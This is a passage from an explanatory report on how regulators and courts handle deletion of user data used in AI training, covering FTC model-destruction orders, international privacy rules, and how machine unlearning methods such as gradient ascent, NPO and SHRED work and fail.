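The user from Fresno can therefore get the 40 rows deleted, unless the exception for expected internal uses applies. They may also have a claim involving the chatbot if it can output something they typed. The amendment does not cover the slight effect of their 40 votes on how often the chatbot adds a caveat.

### When the FTC orders a company to destroy a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and a children's privacy law called COPPA. It has used both to obtain model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy models built on data it wrongly obtained, kept or used.

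Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, agreed to the first of these orders in January 2021. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about a face recognition feature that was on by default. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* reports that the FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the content of people who deactivated their accounts and then kept it indefinitely. The company neither admitted nor denied this.

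The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those people's photos and videos. It also gave the company 90 days to destroy all "Affected Work Product", which means any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. This definition sets no minimum share of such information and doesn't exempt photos from users who had agreed to face recognition. Everalbum could keep the numerical descriptions of a user's face if that user consented within the 90 days, but it had to destroy the models regardless of consent. The company had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury.

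Kurbo, a children's weight-management app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), collected children's data without the parental notice and consent that COPPA requires. It also kept the data indefinitely unless parents asked for its removal, which Millar and Marshall identify as a separate violation. Under an order that a court approved on March 3, 2022, WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's personal information (quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information*, 2022).

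The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about how the company used its data. According to the FTC, Rite Aid ran face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020 without checking the system's accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. In a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

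These orders are meant to deter. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from "any algorithm developed using it", as quoted in Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*. Under earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the models they had built with the data. Another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, drew this contrast in a statement reported by JOLT Digest. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so their cases didn't test whether a court would impose this remedy on a company that fought it.

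### Would an order cover a reward model?

Suppose the developer promised to delete rated chats within 30 days of a request, but kept the user's 40 comparisons and replayed them in May. That is close to the broken promise in the Everalbum case. A reward model trained on those comparisons would have been developed "in part" using them, so an order with a similar definition would cover it, even if the model outputs only scores and can't reproduce the landlord's letter. A reward model might therefore be anonymous in Europe, fall outside California's definition and still have to be destroyed under an FTC order.

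A chatbot trained with DPO on the comparisons would be covered in the same way. An RLHF chatbot learns from the reward model's scores instead, so under the wording of the Everalbum order, its developer could argue that the chatbot never used the comparisons. That argument would be harder to make under the Rite Aid order, which, according to Inside Privacy, extended to models "derived from" the images. It would fail under either order if the reinforcement learning stage reused the user's prompts.

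The October model is a harder case because the developer trained it before breaking any promise. Everalbum's definition has no start date, so a literal copy would include that model too. A developer would surely negotiate for a narrower definition.

An order like this is a very wasteful way to remove one person's influence. The developer would have to destroy a reward model trained on a million comparisons because of 40 of them, and could then train a nearly identical one on the other 999,960. The order makes more sense as a punishment and a warning. A developer that accurately told users how long it keeps ratings is unlikely to face one. Users also can't obtain such an order themselves, because only the FTC can bring the case.

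### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The FTC has recently shown less interest in this remedy. On March 30, 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid in a case that looked well suited to the remedy. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company access to the data of millions of users, contrary to its privacy promises. The company, Clarifai, used their photos to train face recognition models. The settlement prohibits OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. It also lacks the compliance program found in many earlier privacy orders, as Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out.

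That same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures" but still an option (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). Hughes and Whitford note that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required no deletion either. The FTC has also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. Hogan Lovells sees this as a sign of a lighter approach to AI (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The FTC still orders ordinary data deletion. In June 2026, it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

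Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion of 3 million photos on April 7 and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on them, even though the FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai received the photos in 2014 and didn't answer questions about how long it had used the models, so the models may have lost their commercial value long before the company deleted them.

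### A court order to keep what users deleted

Lawsuits in the United States can also force a developer to keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

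A May 13 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. One reason was that OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether, without an order, it would set aside the chats marked for deletion. The publishers had also submitted evidence that the number of deleted chats was significant.

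The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most businesses using OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu plans or businesses whose data OpenAI never stores. A Plus user who deleted the chat about the landlord on May 20 would normally have expected it to be gone by June 19. Instead, OpenAI moved it to a separate store.

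OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after four and a half months. The company continued to hold a limited set of chats from April to September 2025 because the Times was still demanding them, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

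A developer can't use a preservation order to justify further training. Only a small legal and security team could access OpenAI's separate store, and only to meet legal obligations. Preservation orders can also delay the destruction of a model. The Everalbum order let the company keep anything a court required it to keep, provided it destroyed the material within 30 days after that requirement ended.

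Deleting a chat protects the user partly because it leaves nothing to leak or hand over. Keeping the chat in a locked store gives the user less of that protection.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea, India and China

These four countries differ on whether a developer needs consent to train on conversations, whether withdrawing consent stops future use, and whether an authority can order a company to change or destroy a model.

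The UK kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, so a developer can rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. A person can stop future use of their data by withdrawing consent or by successfully objecting. Under section 149 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator can order a company to take specified steps or stop using data. That is probably broad enough to cover changes to a model, although the Act doesn't mention models. In 2022 the regulator used this power to order Clearview AI, a face recognition company, to delete UK residents' data, and Clearview challenged the order.

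South Korea has gone furthest in applying deletion rules to models. In January 2025 its regulator, the PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether Apple customers had enough money to pay. Alipay had built it on data that another company, Kakao Pay, sent without its users' consent, including data about people who had no connection with Apple. Korean law gives the regulator no specific power over models, but Article 64, as translated in Prighter's *Corrective Measures*, lets it order any "other measures necessary" to protect personal information. In June 2026 a Seoul court upheld the penalty against Kakao Pay. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court found consent to identity checks and billing didn't cover building the model. The case didn't concern the order to Alipay, so the ruling supports the regulator's view of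 consent more than its order to destroy the model.

Korea's regulator describes the country's law as "largely consent-based" in PIPC (2026). However, guidelines from August 2025 also let companies rely on contracts or legitimate interest when using existing user data to improve AI services, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*. Under Article 37, translated in Prighter's *Suspension of Processing of Personal Information*, people can withdraw consent or demand that a company suspend its use of their data. The company must comply without delay unless an exception applies. The regulator plans to publish a reform of the whole framework by the end of 2026, partly because it believes people are tired of consent requests.

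India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act does not include legitimate interest as a general ground for using personal data. A developer normally needs consent, although the Act also allows a company to use data that a person volunteered for a stated purpose, as long as the person hasn't objected. A thumbs-up on a form that clearly mentions training might qualify. If a person withdraws consent, the company must stop using the data within a reasonable time and erase it unless a law requires keeping it. Under the rules published in November 2025, these duties start in May 2027. The same rules require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for certain government purposes, so some data will remain after a person withdraws consent. India's Data Protection Board can issue binding directions, but the Act gives it no explicit power to order a model destroyed.

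China's Personal Information Protection Law requires consent unless one of a few listed grounds applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply the same requirement to training data. If a person withdraws consent, the company must stop using the data and delete it. If deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 allows only storage and security measures. Read literally, this would prevent a developer from running a model that still contained the data, since running a model is neither storage nor a security measure. Authorities can order corrections and suspend a service, and the generative AI rules require providers to retrain models that produce illegal content. Neither the law nor the rules explicitly provide for destroying a model because of how a company obtained the training data.

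### Meeting all of these rules at once

| | Stored record | Future training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Erasure, if one of six grounds applies | Stops after withdrawal or a successful objection | Covered if someone could extract personal data |
| California | Deletion on request, with broad exceptions | No separate right; stops if the record is deleted | Possibly covered if the system can output the person's data |
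| FTC | Deletion if ordered after a violation | Banned if the order says so | Destruction if ordered; less favored since 2025 |
| UK | Much as in the EU | Much as in the EU | General power to order changes |
| South Korea | Destruction after a successful request | Stops on request, with exceptions | Regulator has ordered destruction |
| India, from May 2027 | Erasure after withdrawal, but some data kept for a year | Stops within a reasonable time | No explicit power to order destruction |
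| China | Deletion after withdrawal, or storage only | Stops after withdrawal | Correction or suspension of the service |

A developer that wants one policy for all these places would have to meet the permission rules of India and China, where it can't rely on legitimate interest, and the deadline in South Korea, where the enforcement decree of the privacy act gives companies ten days to act on a request for deletion or suspension. It would have to ask for consent specifically to train on conversations and ratings, let people withdraw it without giving a reason, and remove their rows from every training file, including the replay store, within ten days. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes similar guidelines in Singapore, under which a vague reference to "product improvement" isn't enough where large-scale training requires consent. If a court or a law such as India's requires the developer to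 keep the data longer, the developer would need to put it in a locked store that no training run can read.

A developer could instead apply each country's rules only to that country's users, as OpenAI did when it treated European chats differently after the preservation order ended. The developer would then have to keep a country label on every row, even after separating the row from the user's account.

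For trained models, the developer would have to test whether anyone can extract personal data and keep a list of which datasets went into which model. Without that list, it couldn't show a Korean or American regulator that a model was free of unlawfully kept data, and it might have to delete more models than necessary. None of these regimes clearly requires a developer to remove the influence of 40 lawfully used comparisons from a model that reveals nothing about the person who made them.

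## How machine unlearning works on an aligned model

A developer may need to remove the influence of someone's data from a model, because a regulator orders it or because the model has started repeating that person's address. The reliable way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computation by altering the existing model.

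### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence it wants to keep. For the user with 40 comparisons, the forget set is those 40 rows and the retain set is the other 999,960.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare the probabilities of all the models that might result. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition of exact unlearning. For every set $T$ of possible models,

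$$P\big(A(D_r) \in T\big) = P\big(U(A(D), D_r, D_f) \in T\big)$$

Here $D$ is all the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The left side is the chance that training on the retain set alone produces a model in $T$. The right side is the chance that training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set produces one. Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically, and so does sharded training. Sharded training confines each person's data to one part of a model, so only that part needs retraining.

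Approximate unlearning lets the two probabilities differ a little:

$$P\big(U(A(D), D_r, D_f) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D_r) \in T\big) + \delta$$

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between them, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the developer retrained the model or used unlearning. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, examining the model can make the observer at most 52% sure which method the developer used. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the limit is 73%, and if it is 10, the limit is 99.995%. Researchers borrowed the formula from differential privacy, which applies a similar limit to training.

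*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that this standard can be stricter than necessary, because it protects people against the most knowledgeable attacker imaginable. It proposes a definition that depends on the state of the system after a deletion. For language models, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the looser goal of a model that no longer memorizes the forget set and preserves everything else. A chatbot that never again produced the landlord's letter could meet this goal even if the user's votes still made it add caveats slightly more often.

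### Why a set of weights proves nothing

The definitions compare the probabilities of many possible models, but a developer has only one model to show. As with judging whether a die is fair from one roll, nobody can tell from that model alone whether the procedure that produced it was sound.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can result from training with a person's data or without it. Each training step depends on the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contained the person's data with a matching batch that didn't, then present the log as proof that it had never used the data. Thudi and colleagues showed that this forgery was possible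 with standard models and datasets, and concluded that a developer can prove only that it ran a suitable procedure.

Forging a log now looks harder than it did in 2021. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), later researchers found that exact forgery is unrealistic on real computers, and that forgery in general is difficult and leaves detectable traces. This makes training logs better evidence, but the weights are no more informative than before. Preference data can produce matching gradients without any forgery. If two paid raters saw the same two drafts and both chose the one with the caveat, their rows are identical, and the weights can't show which row the developer used.

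One response is for the developer to prove that it carried out the unlearning procedure correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the developer do this without revealing the data.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

The simplest approximate method is to run training backward. Ordinary training makes the text in the training data more probable, and gradient ascent makes the text in the forget set less probable by minimizing

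$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls toward minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed in a simple model that each step pushes about as hard after the model has forgotten an example as before. The weights keep moving, and since the model uses them for everything else too, it soon writes gibberish. In tests on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors, gradient ascent briefly made the model more like a retrained one. Then its general performance fell to zero.

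Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before unlearning, so the fraction, call it $q$, starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. The added 1 gives the loss a floor: when $q$ reaches zero, the logarithm is zero and can't fall further. The number $\beta$ controls how soon the push fades, and the factor $2/\beta$ makes the first step exactly as strong as in gradient ascent. Every later step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by

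$$\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1 + q^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the text has become a hundred times less probable, this multiplier is 0.02, so the model almost stops changing. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Combined with training on the retain set, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU.

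NPO is the DPO loss without the chosen reply. It suits the landlord's address, which the developer wants the model to stop producing, but it doesn't suit a vote, even though DPO was designed for preference data. If the developer applied NPO to the reply with the caveat because the user had chosen it, the model would learn to avoid such replies, whereas a model that had never trained on the comparison would have no particular tendency to avoid them.

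### Influence-based updates

A more principled method estimates how the weights would have turned out without an example and moves them there in one step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + H^{-1} g$$

Here $w$ is the current weights, $g is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of how the gradient on the remaining data changes as each weight changes. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing one example leaves a sum of $-g$, and multiplying $g$ by $H^{-1}$ gives the change in weights that brings the sum approximately back to zero.

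*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) proved an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for this method on linear models, using random noise to hide the remaining error. But the Hessian for a language model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, and Zhang and colleagues consider such methods intractable at that scale.

A reward model might be an exception. Its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of perhaps 4,096 features, and a linear score gives the comparison loss the simple shape that the proof requires. The Hessian for that layer would have about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. A developer that trained only this layer on people's comparisons could in principle remove 40 of those comparisons with a guarantee. Developers normally train the lower layers on the comparisons too, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole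 model.

Certified methods now exist for neural networks too, including the one in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025). But as *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) points out, guarantees have mostly required simple models or changes to the original training, and most researchers judge unlearning by experiment instead.

### Output suppression

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks any reply containing the landlord's address. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call this output suppression and distinguish it from removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data. They also count extra training as suppression if it only makes a model less likely to produce something. By that standard, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression too, since neither guarantees that the data's influence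 is gone. They observe that such methods have more in common with alignment than with unlearning.

Lawyers also use "unlearning" loosely. The law review article *Forget Me Not?* defines it as selectively removing or suppressing data. The difference between removal and suppression may not matter much to the landlord as long as the filter works, but it matters to a user who wants 40 votes taken out of the model, because the votes don't correspond to any particular output that a filter could block.

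### Correcting the reward model, then the chatbot

In RLHF, unlearning has to start with the reward model, because a chatbot retrained against the old reward model would relearn the preferences in the deleted comparisons.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (December 2025) did this in two phases in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, though their aim was to improve bad replies. They trained models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on dialogue or summarization and had each one answer 500 held-back prompts. Between 24% and 29% of the answers scored below a threshold they had set with the help of human judgments. For each bad answer, they looked for the comparisons that had probably caused it by finding the closest matches in the reward model's internal features. One model had recommended leggings for a job interview, and the search led to a comparison about comfortable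 casual clothes.

In the first phase, Liu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the reward model to reverse what it had learned from those comparisons. In the second, they trained the chatbot to score well under the corrected reward model on the prompts it had answered badly, with a penalty for changing its behavior on the others. The unlearned comparisons were about 2% of the reward model's training data, and the second phase used about 3% as much data as the original reinforcement learning. The experiments ran on eight A100 chips. GPT-4 judged the chatbots' answers against those of the same models before RLHF, and the chatbots' win rate rose by 4 to 13 percentage points after unlearning. For Llama 2 7B trained with PPO, it rose from 68.4% to 72.5%. Some of this gain could come from the extra training on difficult prompts.

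None of this would satisfy a user who wants their influence removed. Liu and colleagues rejected retraining partly because it would remove the comparisons' influence on the whole model, including on prompts where the comparisons helped. Their penalty is designed to preserve that influence. They also measured the quality of the replies and did not test whether someone could still detect the comparisons.

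The first phase can also overshoot when used to erase a comparison. Under the reward model's loss, the comparison's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the chosen reply's lead in points. This factor is 0.27 when the chosen reply is one point ahead, and it rises to 0.95 if gradient ascent continues until that reply is three points behind. The reversal therefore speeds up as it goes, and nothing makes it stop where the reward model would have been without the comparison. The model can easily end up preferring the reply the user rejected.

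To remove the 40 comparisons properly, a developer would do better to repeat preference training without them and leave the user's prompts out of the reinforcement learning. If the developer had also fine-tuned the starting model on replies the user chose, it would first have to redo that fine-tuning without those replies.

Liu and colleagues argue that a developer cannot unlearn comparisons directly from a language model, because the model produces single replies, not comparisons. That is true of their RLHF setup, but DPO trains the language model on comparisons, so a developer could unlearn them by reversing the DPO loss. The developer would have the same difficulty knowing when to stop.

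### Why the order of training matters

An aligned model has gone through several stages of training, and their order affects what unlearning does. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, math problems and refusals of unsafe requests. It made four versions of each model, training on the refusals first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals from all of them in the same way.

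The results differed greatly between versions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO lowered the log probability of a refusal by 2.2, 2.2 and 3.4 points when refusals had come first, second and third in training, but by only 0.7 when they had come last. In the scores Yu and colleagues list, unlearning was slowest for the last position in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method (they report 14 in the text). In the larger models, the effect on math accuracy varied by around 20 percentage points depending on the order. This suggests that feedback data may be harder to unlearn, since developers usually do preference training near the end.

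Yu and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression. Take two models that learned the same datasets in different orders, and let $d_0$ be the difference between their weights. If both go through $t$ steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference becomes

$$d_t = (I + M)^t\, d_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ depends only on the step size and the forget set. Any part of the difference that the forget set can affect grows exponentially. The two models' predictions therefore move apart, and eventually they can't both match the same retrained model.

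The proof assumes there is one correct retrained model for both training orders. A developer knows the order in which it trained its own model and could aim to match a model retrained in that order, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The result is a bigger problem for someone who downloads a model, knows nothing about its training history and tries to make it unlearn data using only the forget set.

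### Keeping other people's data to delete one person's

Unlearning is a form of further training, so it can cause unintended forgetting like any other update. Developers usually protect against this by adding a loss on the retain set, which amounts to replay. Most methods for language models need this, so a developer may have to keep other people's records to honor one person's request.

Yu and colleagues report that many unlearning methods use a sample of retained data about as large as the forget set, on the assumption that generic text is good enough, though harder tasks may require much more. To unlearn 40 comparisons, a developer might need only a few hundred rows from paid raters, so unlearning is a weak reason to keep an archive of a million rows indefinitely. The developer has a stronger reason to keep the archive if it plans to retrain.

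*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retain set in effect determines what a model forgets. If the developer unlearns the landlord's letter and the retain set contains nothing about tenancy law, the model might lose its knowledge of deposits along with the address. The most useful rows to keep are therefore those most like the deleted ones, which may come from only a few people if the subject is rare.

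The methods also need the forget set while they run. If a developer deletes the user's 40 rows before unlearning, it can no longer calculate a gradient on them. It would have to unlearn the rows from every model that had trained on them, then delete them, all before the GDPR's deadline for answering the request. It could block other uses of the rows in the meantime. But if an update after the deletion brought the landlord's address back, the developer would no longer have the rows it needed to repeat the unlearning.

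Suppression can require keeping the data even longer because, as Bogen and colleagues note, a filter may need a copy of the information it blocks. The developer could store a scrambled fingerprint of the address instead, but a fingerprint catches only exact matches, so a reply with "St." instead of "Street" would get through.

### Methods that store less

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method that needs no separate retain set. In a typical record, names, dates and other specific details are harder to predict than grammar and common phrases, even after a model has memorized the text. In each record to be forgotten, the method selects the least predictable tokens and trains the model to give them no probability. It trains the model to keep its old probabilities for all the other tokens, so the ordinary words in the landlord's letter serve as the retain set.

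Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with earlier methods. The table shows two of their tests, one on real people and other well-known entities and one on facts planted in a model's training data. A good method lowers the scores in the first and third columns and preserves those in the second.

| | Needs retain set | Real entities: knowledge left | Real entities: general ability | Planted facts: text recited |
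|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 80.1 | 63.5 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the data | – | Not available | Not available | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 8.1 | 24.5 | 0.39 |
| NPO | Yes | 50.6 | 60.5 | 0.96 |
| Cross-entropy unlearning | Yes | 26.5 | 58.2 | 0.43 |
| SHRED | No | 27.7 | 56.5 | 0.11 |

NPO preserved the model's general ability, but the model still recited nearly all of the planted text. SHRED, which uses no retain set, did best on that text and almost matched the retrained model. On real entities, cross-entropy unlearning was slightly better than SHRED on both measures. SHRED also did more damage in a test on news articles. It cut recitation from 0.58 to 0.20, close to the retrained model's 0.21, but the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.55 to 0.39.

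SHRED still needs the forget set. Thudi and colleagues describe an older method, amnesiac machine learning, that does not. It records how each example changed the weights during training and later subtracts that change. For a model with 7 billion weights, one such record would take about 14 gigabytes, so records for a million comparisons would take 14 petabytes. Because the records would come from people's data, they might also have to be deleted. A developer that has already erased the user's rows and kept no such record has little choice but to retrain.

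### How often unlearning fails

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test the procedure by running it many times, because a single model can't show whether it works. In each run, they train on a random half of a pool of batches, unlearn that half, and use the resulting model to guess which batches were in it. If unlearning is perfect, the guesses should be right about half the time. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

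For methods with a mathematical guarantee, this lower limit was very small. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and an approximate Hessian method, it often exceeded 50 or 60. When $\varepsilon$ is 50, seeing the model can change an attacker's estimate of the odds that a record was in the training data by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is no protection. The tests used small images and Shakespeare's text, and assumed an attacker who knows the starting weights and the order of the data, so they may exaggerate the risk for a commercial chatbot. A small lower limit also doesn't prove that unlearning worked. Repeating the whole process for a large chatbot would be far too expensive, but a developer might manage it for a reward model.

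Most unlearning tests for language models ask the model about the material it was meant to forget. Peleg and colleagues consider existing benchmarks unreliable and want tests to ask about the same facts in many different ways. Yu and colleagues showed why this matters by teaching a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two wordings of the same answer and then making it unlearn one of them. The other wording survived in four of the six training orders they tried.

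A model can also forget too much. If it assigns the landlord's letter a lower probability than similar letters it was never trained on, that suggests the developer deleted the letter. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) lists this as a privacy risk, known as the Streisand effect.

A model that passes an unlearning test may still recover the removed material after further training. In the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, brief retraining brought back facts the model seemed to have forgotten. That forgetting was accidental, but a developer testing only the model's answers would have mistaken it for successful unlearning. Hu and colleagues report that SHRED resists attempts to restore forgotten material, though they were testing their own method.

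Compressing a model can reverse unlearning as well. Developers often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which rounds its weights to a few possible values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.031 to 0.033. Both numbers round to 0.03, so the change disappears. Unlearning methods that alter each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the model, are the most vulnerable. Developers should therefore test the compressed version that users will get, and test it again after every update.

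### Is unlearning the right remedy?

Bogen and colleagues think the main problem is that people expect unlearning to achieve several different things, and that better methods won't solve this. Deleting a record from the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce the same information. The model might have learned the landlord's address from another tenant's letter, or it might produce a correct phone number because it has learned the format of phone numbers. A user can also paste the letter into a new conversation, and the model will then use it as if nothing had been deleted. Suppression, by contrast, can hide the address without removing it. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and they want courts and policymakers to judge developers by whether they made reasonable efforts.

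Marino and colleagues reply that researchers should close these gaps instead of giving up on unlearning. They would reserve the term "unlearning" for methods that change a model's parameters and assess filters separately, which would clear up some of the confusion. But their case rests on uses under the EU's AI Act, such as improving a model's accuracy by removing mislabeled examples, where success is easy to measure and nobody needs a privacy guarantee. They deliberately exclude deletion under the GDPR, and they accept that at large scale nobody can directly measure how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one.

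Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that if someone's complaint is that a company used their data without consent, removing it from training may be enough, whatever the model can still produce. This applies to the user who wants 40 feedback votes withdrawn. Retraining the reward model and repeating the later stages without those votes would fully address the complaint. For the landlord, who mainly wants the chatbot to stop giving out an address, a filter may be enough until the next retraining.

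## How deletion changes a model's behavior

A filter leaves the model as it was, but retraining and unlearning can both change how it behaves. Some of the change comes from losing what the deleted records taught, which would happen even with perfect retraining. The rest is a side effect of the method used to remove them. If $B$ is any measure of behavior, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

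$$B_{\text{unlearned}} - B_{\text{original}} = \big(B_{\text{retrained}} - B_{\text{original}}\big) + \big(B_{\text{unlearned}} - B_{\text{retrained}}\big)$$

Unlearning can change a model's behavior both by removing information and through side effects of the method. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests, would refuse 94% if the developer retrained it without the data, and refuses 88% after unlearning. Losing the data accounts for one percentage point of the drop, and the unlearning method accounts for the other six. A developer that cited the full seven points as a reason to refuse deletion would be blaming the user for a drop caused mostly by its own choice of method.

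### When 40 comparisons can flip a preference

The user's 40 comparisons are 0.004% of the million, and deleting them would have no measurable effect on most subjects. On a rare subject, the effect could be large. Suppose that only 60 comparisons involve requests for help with secretly tracking a former partner's phone. People preferred a refusal in 45 of them, including all 40 of the user's, and a helpful answer in the other 15. A reward model fitted only to these 60 comparisons would score refusal $\ln(45/15) = 1.10$ points higher, which corresponds to a 75% chance that a person prefers it. Without the user's comparisons, 5 favor refusal and 15 favor a helpful answer. The difference becomes $\ln(5/15) = -1.10$ and the chance falls to 25%, so the reward model would favor the helpful answer instead.

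Reinforcement learning can magnify the flip. If $\Delta r$ is refusal's lead, the formula for the best model under RLHF gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{comply})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is ten times as likely to refuse as to comply, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before the deletion, the trained model refuses 90 times for each time it complies. Afterward the ratio is 1.1 to 1, so refusals fall from 99% to 53% of responses.

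This toy case leaves out generalization, in which comparisons about one kind of request also affect how the reward model scores responses to others. Suppose the developer also has 600 comparisons about installing spyware and similar requests, 540 of which favor refusal, and each counts a tenth as much as a comparison about phone tracking. Together they add the equivalent of 54 comparisons for refusal and 6 against. Deleting the user's rows then reduces refusal's lead from 1.55 to 1.03, so refusal still scores higher. Generalization can also weaken refusal, since thousands of comparisons about ordinary phone problems favor helpful answers.

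An ordinary user would also be unlikely to ask for help with stalking 40 times and prefer a refusal each time. A paid tester assigned to the subject might well, but paid testers are easier to replace. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that when OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it wanted raters to reproduce its researchers' preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions, and agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. Another tester with the same instructions could supply much the same 40 judgments.

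### Some records matter far more than others

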